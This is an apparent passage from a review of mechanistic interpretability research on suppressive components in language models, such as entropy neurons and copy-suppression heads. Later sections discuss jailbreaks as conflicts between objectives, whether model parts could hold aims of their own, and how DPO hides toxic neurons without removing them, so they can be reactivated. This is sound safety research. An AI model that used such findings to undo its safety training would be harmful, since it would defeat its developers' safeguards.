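|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 72% |
| B | 2.0 | 12% | 1.2 | 22% |
| C | 0.0 | 2% | 0.0 | 7% |

The order of the tokens is unchanged, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75. The loss rises by 0.19 if A comes next and falls by 1.41 if C does. Head 10.7 has the same kind of tradeoff, but the neuron's applies to all tokens together.

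The direction of the effect depends on what the stream already contains. If $x$ has a component pointing against $v$, adding $v$ may cancel it, which shortens the vector and makes the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction to neuron 945 (a cosine similarity of −0.886), and raising its activation lowered the entropy. In some cases, raising neuron 945 itself also lowered the entropy. Cancellation might explain some of these cases, but they left the question open. They cautioned that forcing a neuron to fixed values doesn't show that the model uses it as a general control on uncertainty.

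### Testing the mechanism

Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated a neuron twice to measure how much of its effect passes through $\sigma$. The first time, they recorded the absolute change in loss, which is the total effect (TE). The second time, they held $\sigma$ at its original value, which gives the direct effect (DE). The share of the effect that passes through layer normalization is $1 - DE/TE$.

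The six entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small were compared with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The random neurons' direct effect, which excludes anything that passes through layer normalization, was almost the same as their total effect. The entropy neurons' direct effect was much smaller than their total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through layer normalization in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

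Because these figures use absolute changes, they measure how much a neuron matters but not whether it helps on balance. Two single-neuron studies do separate good effects from bad. Stolfo and colleagues capped one neuron in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378 (layer, then neuron), at its average activation. The loss then fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly but rose sharply on confident mistakes, such as continuing "Mes" with "otherapy". The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had the same pattern of effects.

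Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, later removed normalization from GPT-2 models by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and retraining briefly after each replacement. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization, which is consistent with the proposed mechanism. That version was also more overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons explains all of the increase in overconfidence, since removing normalization disturbs every layer. Retraining with normalization left in place also weakened the neurons.

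The same paper found that direct logit attribution, which treats $\sigma$ as fixed, gave estimates of the direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads that were off by about half the effects' size on average. The method can miss entropy neurons, and its estimates for heads are rough.

### A case study on repeated text

Repetition makes a model very confident, because induction heads can copy what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages of web text and measured the activations of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. Four of the six changed substantially during the second copy. When the researchers held neuron 11.2378 at its average activation from the first copy, the model's entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been preventing much of the extra confidence. On naturally repeated six-token phrases, the same intervention reduced entropy by up to 20%.

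Not all the neurons worked this way. Limiting 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so those two had been making the model more confident during repetition. Neuron 11.2870 fired strongly only at the start of a repetition, when it is least certain that the text will keep repeating. For instance, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else.

To see what activates neuron 11.2378, the researchers switched off induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Switching off the most important head cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced that head's output with its average over the repeated passages, the activation stayed at about 8. This average contains little information about which token comes next, but it can still indicate that text is being repeated. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly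 to repetition in general, whereas a copy-suppressing head depends on which word the model is about to repeat.

### Falling back on common words

Flattening all the logits is a crude way to express uncertainty because, in the limit, it gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, including thousands that almost never occur. With no useful context, a model minimises loss by predicting the token frequency distribution, in which each token's probability is its share of the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's predictions tended to be closer to this distribution when they were less certain.

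Token frequency neurons shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, adding a tenth of each token's log frequency to its logit raises the common token's logit by $0.1\ln 1000 \approx 0.69$ relative to the other's, which doubles the odds of the common token over the rarer one. The researchers identified these neurons by ablating each neuron in the last layer and then restoring the logits' original component along the frequency direction. For some neurons, restoring it undid much of the ablation's effect.

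One of these neurons, 23.417 in Pythia 410M, moves predictions towards the token frequency distribution by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. The neuron raises entropy on ordinary text, but limiting it on repeated text also raised entropy, so there it was making the model more confident.

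Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, extended this work to Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with up to 405 billion parameters. In each they found a single direction in the residual stream that the unembedding converts into approximate log frequencies. The position of the final state along that direction, $\lambda$, measures how much a prediction relies on frequency:

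$$p(\text{token}\mid\text{context}) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(\text{token})^{\lambda}\times L_{\text{context}}(\text{token})$$

The second factor is everything the context contributes. Well into a passage, $\lambda$ averaged 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B. It dropped below zero in the 70B model, so the 70B model pushes common tokens down when it has plenty of context.

Liu and colleagues argue that any neuron or head controls how much the model relies on token frequency by writing along this direction, and that token frequency neurons are one example. On their account, writing against the direction should move predictions away from the frequency distribution, yet neuron 23.417 suppresses common tokens and moves predictions towards that distribution. The two papers may not contradict each other, because one measures the direction in the residual stream and the other in the logits.

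Unlike uniform flattening, a shift towards common words can change the answer. On a problem about sharing cookies, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left out the birthday boy. The more informative continuation, "invited", had a 16% probability, lower than the comma's. When Liu and colleagues scaled $\lambda$ down to 65% of its value, the model chose "invited" and reached the right answer. Over 1,536 school mathematics problems, the change raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.4%. However, only two of the nine models they tested improved significantly, even with the best setting for each model picked afterwards.

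### What the neurons add to the calibration view

Entropy neurons are better evidence for calibration machinery than head 10.7 in one respect, because a component that rescales every logit has no other obvious purpose. The argument from weight decay is less secure than it looked in GPT-2. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found that the neurons in Llama-3-8B that write into the effective null space and barely affect individual logits had smaller weight norms than other neurons. Their weight norms are therefore no sign that training kept them despite a larger weight-decay penalty. The rise in loss when Baroni and colleagues ablated such neurons in GPT-2 Medium is more direct evidence that they are useful.

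But lowering confidence in general is different from opposing an answer. In the table above, a head that subtracted 2.5 from A's logit would make B the top choice, which shrinking all the logits uniformly can't do. Tighidet and colleagues provide a test of this in five models, using prompts that state a falsehood and then ask about the same fact. Ablating the entropy neurons changed whether the answer came from the prompt, from memory or from neither in only 0.1% to 1% of cases. On similar prompts, Campregher and colleagues had changed far more of GPT-2's answers by amplifying two copy-suppressing heads.

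Tighidet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying, because the few answers that changed when they ablated these neurons often became copies of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of answers that had come from neither the prompt nor the model's memory became copies of the falsehood in the prompt, compared with 0.2% when they ablated random neurons. But only 0.5% of remembered facts became copies, fewer than the 0.9% for random neurons. This is weak evidence that the neurons make the model rely on memory over the prompt.

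Entropy neurons also do not explain how later training changes a model's confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that training on the cross-entropy loss should produce calibrated models under certain conditions, but gives no such assurance for later reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights. The differences in confidence must therefore come from elsewhere, or from different inputs to the same neurons.

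## The training-artifact view: suppression as a correction of earlier learning

Better calibration may explain why a suppressive component is useful, but not why it is separate from the heads that copy. According to the training-artifact view, they are separate because training first produces heads that copy too readily and later, instead of changing those heads, adds others that subtract from their output.

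### Theories of why negative heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative theories of why heads like 10.7 form. The first is that they form to reduce overconfidence, by keeping predictions away from near-certainty, where a higher logit barely lowers the loss. If so, a head that is just forming should help most on text where the model gives a wrong token a very high probability.

On the second theory, negative heads correct naive copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Early heads may learn this rule and apply it everywhere, including after "All's fair in love and", where it wrongly makes "love" more likely. If so, negative heads should form alongside or after the heads that copy. Researchers can check this with *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training.

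The third theory applies only to models such as GPT-2 that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If $w_t$ is the vector for token $t$, the embedding alone contributes

$$w_t \cdot w_t = |w_t|^2$$

to that token's own logit. This is always positive and tends to be large, so before any layer has acted, the model leans towards predicting that every token will immediately repeat. A head that formed to cancel this should attend mainly to the current token early in training. The copy suppressors in Pythia, which has separate matrices, show that this can't be the general explanation.

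The function words that head 10.7 fails to suppress do not help decide between the theories. Copying them in early heads is of little use, but these words also have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token in GPT-2 Small, so the model is less likely to be overconfident about them or to repeat them immediately.

Another possible cause is dropout, the random deletion of activations during training, which may strengthen suppression and self-repair (other components compensating for a missing one) but isn't necessary for either. Dropout could encourage suppression because a copy suppressor partly makes up for a missing copying head by subtracting less. But Pythia's copy suppressors formed without dropout, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in models trained without it, along with late MLP layers that lower the score of the model's most likely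 token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families and still called the reason for it a mystery.

McDougall and colleagues also warn that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it lowers the loss in the finished model. For example, head 10.7 may have begun to suppress related word forms only after it formed. Measuring the finished head therefore can't show which theory is right.

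### A stage at which the wrong name wins

Dahiya and Blondin used Pythia's checkpoints to follow the Mary-and-John task through training. They measured how often the model gave Mary, the correct name, a higher logit than John, the repeated one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Pythia's 160M-parameter model started near that level, fell to 0.317 at step 2,000 of 143,000, and later rose to nearly perfect accuracy. The 410M and 1B models showed the same decline and recovery.

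The 160M model improved in general while it got worse at this task. Its loss on a fixed sample of its training corpus fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would not have noticed the drop in task performance.

The decline recurred in all nine additional 160M runs, which varied the random seed, data order or initial weights. Their lowest accuracies averaged 0.277. The decline also recurred with new names and sentence templates, and on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar.

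At the lowest point, the 160M model gave John an average probability of 2.4% and Mary 1.2%. On almost 99% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name. This counts against the narrow form of the overconfidence theory, since John's probability was far below the range where extra confidence stops helping. But the prompts are artificial, and the model may have been very confident about copied words in ordinary text at that stage.

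### The copying heads

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for heads that caused the wrong preference. They replaced the output of one head at a time and selected the heads whose replacement helped the correct name, which left 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model. They then tested the same 21 heads on other prompts.

For this test, they replaced each head's output with a neutral *control mean*, the average of that head's output at the final position over many prompts in which no name repeats. An output taken from another prompt might have carried that prompt's name, and an improvement could then have come from the new name competing with John. The names and templates used for the averages did not appear in the test prompts.

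The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.80 at 160M, 0.29 at 410M and 0.38 at 1B, so the heads had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin also tried 200 other sets of heads with similar attention patterns and output sizes in the 160M model. The best of these raised the logit difference by 0.06, compared with 1.09 for the selected heads on the same prompts. But in a 160M model that they trained separately, the increase for the selected heads was only slightly larger than for the best of the 200 sets (0.319 compared with 0.316).

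These results show that the heads were harmful, but not that they were copying. To test for copying, the researchers replaced only the information that the selected heads read at the first "John" with information from a prompt that had a different name there. In the 160M model, John's logit fell by about 2.0 and the other name's logit rose by about 2.3. The heads were therefore passing on whichever name stood at that position.

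### The later suppressor

In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin picked the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for Mary, then traced it back through the checkpoints. In the 160M model, this was head 8.9. At the lowest point, it gave the second "John" 0.0088 of its attention from the final position. A thousand steps later this was 0.849, and by the end of training 0.934. Over the same three checkpoints, the head's direct contribution to John's logit went from −0.03 to −1.34 to −6.22.

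Many other things change in a thousand steps of training, so this timing alone doesn't show that the head caused the recovery. To test whether it did, Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's weights into the same head of the early model and changed nothing else. The early model then ran normally, and the copied head computed its output from what the early layers supplied.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
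|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 0.317 | 0.293 | 0.363 |
| Suppressor's attention to the second "John", lowest point | 0.0088 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Same, end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Logit difference, lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Logit difference, end of training | +3.79 | +3.09 | +3.23 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |

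Transplanting only the suppressor head's weights made each early model prefer the correct name on average. Transplanting eight other heads together closed at most 11% of the gap in any model. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressor along with the eight heads that most strongly write the correct name raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%. Much of the recovery therefore came from the suppressor, and some from better promotion of the correct name, Mary.

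Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the early head was already suppressing, but too weakly, by multiplying its output by up to 16. Accuracy in the 160M model rose only from 0.317 to 0.363, and the 410M model also stayed below chance. A small output therefore doesn't explain why suppression started late, because the head still had to learn where to attend and what to write.

The separately trained 160M model had checkpoints every 50 steps around the decline, which show the order in more detail. Copying was reliably harmful by step 1,800, while a group of suppressors that the researchers selected at the end of training became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. Tigges and colleagues found copy suppression heads and name movers both emerging between roughly 2 and 8 billion tokens into training. That is compatible with copying coming first, because the period includes both the official 160M model's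 lowest point, at about 4 billion tokens, and the checkpoint a thousand steps later, at about 6 billion.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin found the same order in two GPT-2 models from Stanford. At training step 1,500, both models preferred the repeated name. Replacing the output of the first MLP block with its output on a prompt without repetition raised the logit difference by 1.1 in one model and 1.5 in the other. Replacing the output of the head that later became the suppressor in the same way changed the difference by only about 0.002. By the end of training, replacing the suppressor's output lowered the logit difference by 1.9 and 1.5. Although the order was the same in both models, the suppressor was a different head in each, 10.10 in one and 10.7 in the other.

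The evidence from OLMo-1B, an open model from a different family, is more limited. Early in training, its accuracy was 0.437. Replacing the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a prompt without repetition raised the logit difference by 0.04 at that stage and lowered it by 5.1 in the finished model. Information about the repetition was therefore slightly harmful at first and later became very useful. The researchers did not trace copying heads or a suppressor in this model.

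A similar sequence appeared on a factual task in which the prompts gave the capitals of two countries and then asked for the first capital again. Accuracy fell from 0.567 to 0.083 and later reached 0.917. The head that eventually lowered the competing answer had almost no effect during the decline. On subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the intervention had a small effect of the same sign throughout training.

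All these suppressors help the model on the task, whereas head 10.7 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small lowers the correct name's score. Dahiya and Blondin's method could not have found such a head, because it selected heads whose removal hurts performance. Whether a suppressor helps or hurts may depend on which name it attends to. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the negative head active on this task in GPT-2 Medium appears to lower the repeated name's score, as in Pythia. Head 10.7 may well have developed in the same way, but the evidence for this comes from related models.

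### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not explain why copying develops first during training. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model has a way to promote the repeated name, or that the order may come from the training data. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to change how copying develops and measure the effect on suppression.

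Their smaller experiments show that the data alone can produce the decline. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. When all three symbols differed, the right answer was the third symbol. When the third symbol repeated the first, the right answer was the second. Between 90% and 98% of the examples followed the first rule, so a model could do well at first by always copying the third symbol. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance after training began. In nine of them, disrupting the repeated symbol helped the model at first and later hurt it.

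The frequency of the exceptions also matters. Dahiya and Blondin mixed sentences like those in the Mary-and-John task into ordinary text and trained an eight-layer model on the mixture. When these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the sequences, the model went through a stage of preferring the wrong name and then recovered. At 30%, it was already above chance at the first evaluation during training. Without any such sentences, it never learned the task. A period of harmful copying is therefore avoidable, at least in a small model. Dahiya and Blondin did not examine whether a separate suppressing head forms, so their results explain the order in which the behaviours appear better than they explain why different heads copy and suppress.

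### A correction or a leftover

The training-artifact view covers two claims with different consequences. One is that a suppressor formed to correct behaviour the model learned earlier in training. The other is that the suppressor is now a leftover that is no longer useful.

The evidence supports the first claim and counts against the second. Removing a useless component should not make the model worse, but replacing Pythia 160M's suppressor at the end of training cut the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, and removing head 10.7 raises GPT-2 Small's loss on web text.

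But removing one head only shows that it is useful to a model that still has all the others. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a word's logit and a suppressor always subtracts 2. Removing the suppressor would leave the logit 2 too high and might raise the loss considerably. Yet a model with a single head that adds 1 would make the same predictions as the original pair. The suppressor is needed here only because the copying head learned to add too much. Real copy suppression is more flexible because it grows with how strongly the model predicts the copied word, and a weaker copying head might not be able to do the same.

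A head's present function is weak evidence about why it formed, because heads can change function during training. In the official 160M model, the group of early copying heads that harmed performance at step 2,000 later became helpful. Tigges and colleagues describe a head in the same model that began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the induction heads present when induction first appeared with those in the finished models, and found an overlap of only about a third. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that some induction heads evolved into heads that convey which task a set of examples demonstrates.

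A suppressor that formed as a correction fits the calibration view well. Naive copying is overconfident because it gives some copied words a higher probability than the rate at which they actually come next, even if that probability is only 2.4%. The calibration view describes what the model gains from suppression, and the order of learning may explain why the gain came from a separate head. The two views conflict only if the suppressor no longer improves the model's predictions, or if a model that learned in a different order would do equally well without one.

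### Changing how copying develops

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, come closest to the experiment that Dahiya and Blondin call for. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with a method called HAPAX, which leaves out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that completes a pair already seen in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss and removed the reward for this kind of copying.

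Skipping selected tokens during training greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens skipped at random scored 93.5%, so the drop did not come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

Heads can learn to suppress even when training never produces the usual burst of induction heads. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads in each model that most consistently attended to the token an induction head would copy. Six of the ten suppressed that token in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the normal model. If suppressors formed only to correct strong copying, the HAPAX model should have few of them.

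This does not refute the training-artifact view, because HAPAX also changes how often copying is right. It removes from the loss every token that copying an earlier continuation would have predicted correctly, so such copying is always wrong on the tokens that remain. The calibration view would therefore also predict more suppression. Repeats of single words also remain in the loss, so the model could still have learned a cruder copying habit that needed correction.

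A better experiment would change when copying develops without making it less reliable. For the first few thousand steps, researchers could exclude from the loss both the cases where copying succeeds and those where it fails, then return to normal training. If suppression develops in response to copying, it should be delayed by about the same amount. Delaying copying seems feasible, since Şahin and colleagues cite work by George Wang and Daniel Murfet (2026) that accelerated, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a very small model by changing the weight of particular tokens.

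A delay would show whether suppression depends on copying, but both views can accept that it does. To test whether the order of learning matters, researchers would need a second model that sees many exceptions from the start, so that it learns when to copy while it learns to copy. Both models would then finish with a long period of training on the same ordinary text. If the second model reached the same loss without separate suppressors, the order of learning would be the likely reason the first one has them. If both ended up with similar suppressors, the data or the architecture would be the more likely cause.

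Researchers could also remove a suppressor from a finished model and briefly retrain the rest. The stronger form of the training-artifact view predicts that the copying heads would adjust and the loss would fully recover. If a late head can correct errors that the copying heads cannot detect, as the calibration view suggests, the loss should stay higher or a new suppressor should replace the old one.

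## The goal-conflict view: competing objectives inside one model

The calibration and training-artifact views both work for a model trained only to predict the next token. The goal-conflict view concerns models trained on several objectives. Pretraining rewards likely text, and post-training then rewards helpful answers, obedience to a developer's rules and refusal of harmful requests. If each objective produces its own components in the model, some prompts will activate components with opposing effects. When a user asks for something dangerous, helpfulness training favours an answer and safety training favours a refusal. On this view, a component that lowers the answer's score comes from the safety objective, and one that weakens the refusal comes from an objective that safety training failed to displace. Researchers could then use suppressive components to find where a model's objectives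 conflict.

### Competing computations or competing aims

The weak version of this view holds that different training objectives leave some computations that raise a given output and others that lower it. The strong version holds that some part of the model represents an outcome of its own and works towards it against the rest of the model. The difference matters for safety because a fixed computation that weakens refusals will do the same thing whatever developers change around it, while a part with its own aim might respond to those changes by producing the same result another way.

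The weak version has several defenders. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt suggested in 2023 that jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) involve competition between capability and safety objectives. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to hallucination, excessive refusal and flattery of the user, and treats them all as evidence about how a system resolves competing pressures.

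Some evidence for the goal-conflict view comes from models given contradictory instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models one instruction in the system prompt, where a developer sets the rules, and an incompatible one in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these trials. A linear probe on its activations predicted which instruction would win with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes), 17 percentage points better than a baseline that used only metadata about the trials. Shifting the activations along a direction built from such probes raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. These results show that the activations both predict and affect which instruction the model follows, but not that a separate part of the model promoted each instruction.

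No one appears to defend the strong version for a known head, neuron or direction. The closest proposals are about whole models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open whether there is any agency outside that character. The underlying network might play the Assistant for reasons of its own, which they call the "masked shoggoth" picture, or it might only run the simulation, which they call the "operating system" picture. Even the masked shoggoth picture attributes aims to the whole network, which would not imply that an individual attention head has them.

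### What an internal goal would look like

The strong version needs evidence that a component represents an outcome and that this representation guides what the model does. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, turn this into something researchers can test. They count an internal state as a goal if

- it forms before the action starts (pre-commitment);
- it produces the same result by different means in different settings (plasticity);
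- it lasts while the action is under way (persistence).

They looked for such states in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, using prompts that listed several subtasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. A set of 122 attention heads encoded the next subtask. To read the encoding, the researchers added the heads' combined output to a separate run of the same model, in which they asked it to describe the operation. The description matched the upcoming subtask about 60% of the time when the output came from the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90% of the time when it came from three tokens before the implementation began. Transplanting the output from a Python program into a C++ one usually made the model carry out the same subtask in C++.

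The encoding persisted throughout the implementation, but the model seems to have rebuilt it repeatedly from the task description in the prompt. When the researchers made a larger set of 250 heads read a different task description partway through, the model switched to the other task's next step about 94% of the time. They also found that models of this size do not reliably keep pursuing a subtask when they meet unexpected obstacles.

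These heads relay a goal that the user supplied. A suppressive component would support the strong version only if it passed the same tests with an aim that did not come from the prompt. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small would probably fail the plasticity test, because it makes copied words less likely whether they are true or false.

### The forbidden-fact task

In *Forbidden Facts* (2023), Tony Wang, Miles Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to find competing objectives in individual components. They told the chat versions of Llama-2 to complete a factual statement truthfully in one word, but not to use a forbidden word. If the statement is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the model can obey both instructions when the forbidden word is "Florida", but not when it is "California".

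Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. The researchers kept only facts that the model knew and on which the ban had a strong effect, so the average for all facts would be lower. The model usually gave its next most likely answer that wasn't a close variant of the forbidden one. For example, if "Football" was correct and forbidden, and the next most likely answers were "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", the model would typically answer "Tennis". We would expect this if something had made the correct answer and its close variants less likely, much as head 10.7 does in GPT-2.

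To find the components responsible, the researchers split the final state of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 contributions: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. They ran each fact twice, once with the correct answer forbidden ($c$) and once with another word forbidden ($n$). They then replaced one component's contribution in run $n$ with its contribution in run $c$ and measured the change in the correct answer's log odds, $\mathrm{LO} = \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$:

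$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i(c) + \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(n)\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j(n)\Big)$$

A negative $\Delta_i$ means component $i$ helps suppress the forbidden answer. For the strongest suppressor, head 18.9, the average was −0.365, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 0.43. Replacing the top 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLP blocks) together reproduced the full suppression. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models needed 36 and 34 components, although they have many more in total than the smaller model.

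The top 35 components suppress the answer at least as much as all 1,057 do together, so the effects of the other 1,022 must roughly cancel out. Some add to the suppression, and those at the bottom of the ranking reduce it. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the lowest-ranked component is a head that multiplies the odds of the forbidden answer by about 1.14.

Tony Wang and colleagues guessed that these opposing parts were "Waluigi components", but did not test the idea. The name comes from Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), which claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite. Nardo argues that rules mostly appear in texts where someone breaks them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants makes a discussion of pink elephants more likely. Nardo also argues that specifying a character takes a lot of information, but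 specifying its opposite takes very little more. Both arguments are about the characters a model simulates, and neither gives a reason to expect a dedicated attention head. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, doubts that the effect applies to simple properties that the training data already contain, and avoiding one word is a very simple property.

Ordinary copying is a more likely explanation. A prompt has to mention a word to forbid it, and a head that copies words from the prompt will then raise that word's logit. The lowest-ranked head in the 13-billion-parameter model fits this description. It gives the forbidden word about a quarter of its attention, and its OV circuit tends to raise the logit of whatever token it attends to. It would probably do the same if the prompt mentioned the word without forbidding it.

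### Suppression without a conflict

The attention heads that most strongly suppress the forbidden word in Llama-2 resemble copy-suppressing heads. The top ten give the word 20% of their attention on average, compared with less than 1% for the other heads, and their OV circuits tend to make the token they attend to less likely. They also attend to the forbidden word more when it is the answer the model would otherwise give. But the group is very mixed. Head 31.27 is among the top 12 suppressors even though it gives the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention. Head 19.13 attends to the word far more and has a slightly more suppressive OV circuit, yet contributes almost nothing to the suppression.

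The researchers noticed that one of the top suppressors, head 27.29, often attends to "California" even when another word is forbidden. When they forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and asked about the Golden Gate Bridge, the model answered "California" with 96.3% probability. After they changed the opening of the system prompt to say the assistant was "from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

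Restoring the suppressors' outputs from the run without the extra words largely reversed the failure. Restoring only the top suppressor's output raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and adding four MLP blocks raised it to 94.3%. The components that normally help the model obey the ban had therefore suppressed a word that was not banned.

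Tony Wang and colleagues conclude that the suppression works more like "messy heuristics" than a simple algorithm. Llama-2 uses many dissimilar components, some of which respond to cues that usually but not always accompany a ban, although a program could do the task by checking each candidate answer against the forbidden word. The researchers could not fully explain how even one suppressor chooses where to attend. They allow that a more capable model might have a cleaner mechanism, or that heads and MLP blocks may be the wrong units of analysis. The same prompt change also made the 13-billion-parameter model fail. They found no such failure in the 70-billion-parameter model, but they had not examined its heads in the same detail.

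The misfire makes it hard to infer conflicting objectives from suppression. "California" was both true and permitted, so the two instructions were compatible, yet the suppressors still lowered the correct answer. The main experiment involves a real conflict, but the researchers wrote it into the prompt. It therefore shows how Llama-2 handles contradictory instructions, not that training left it with contradictory goals.

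### Preference training and toxic text

Better evidence that a later objective can work against an earlier one comes from a study of toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred ($y_+$) and one not ($y_-$), with the loss

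$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{ref}(y_+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{ref}(y_-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability from the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability from the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely and the other text less likely, relative to the original model.

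The researchers first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments. They then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors pointed most closely in the probe's direction, and many of these neurons raised the scores of insults and swear words. Training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. But the neurons' weights barely changed, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

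DPO changed the input to these neurons. A neuron's activation depends on the dot product $k \cdot x$ of its input weights $k$ and the residual stream $x$. After DPO, earlier layers add a small offset $\delta$ to the stream, so the neuron receives $k \cdot (x + \delta)$. If $k \cdot x$ is 2 and $k \cdot \delta$ is −2.5, GPT-2's activation function gives −0.15 instead of 1.95, and the neuron adds almost nothing to the output.

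Many earlier neurons contribute to this offset, even though most of their output vectors shifted in the opposite direction. These neurons are mostly inactive on these prompts, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of its contribution. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are small and spread out because the training method penalises large departures from the original model. The toxic neurons remained usable, and toxicity returned to its original level when the researchers made a few of them easier to activate.

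This is close to the weak version of the view. Pretraining left mechanisms that promote toxic text, and training on a later objective added something that counteracts them. Pythia's suppressors developed similarly, except that the same objective produced both the copying and the correction.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect. In four models that had not undergone DPO, they set these neurons' activations to their average post-DPO values. This reproduced about 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the drop came from small shifts across all the neurons. Depending on the model, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more.

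After training aimed only at reducing toxicity, almost half of the neurons had shifted toward increasing it. DPO only rewards changes in the model's overall output, so individual contributions can move in either direction as long as the total improves. It would therefore be odd to say that these neurons have the goal of producing toxic text.

### Whether later training removes earlier behaviour

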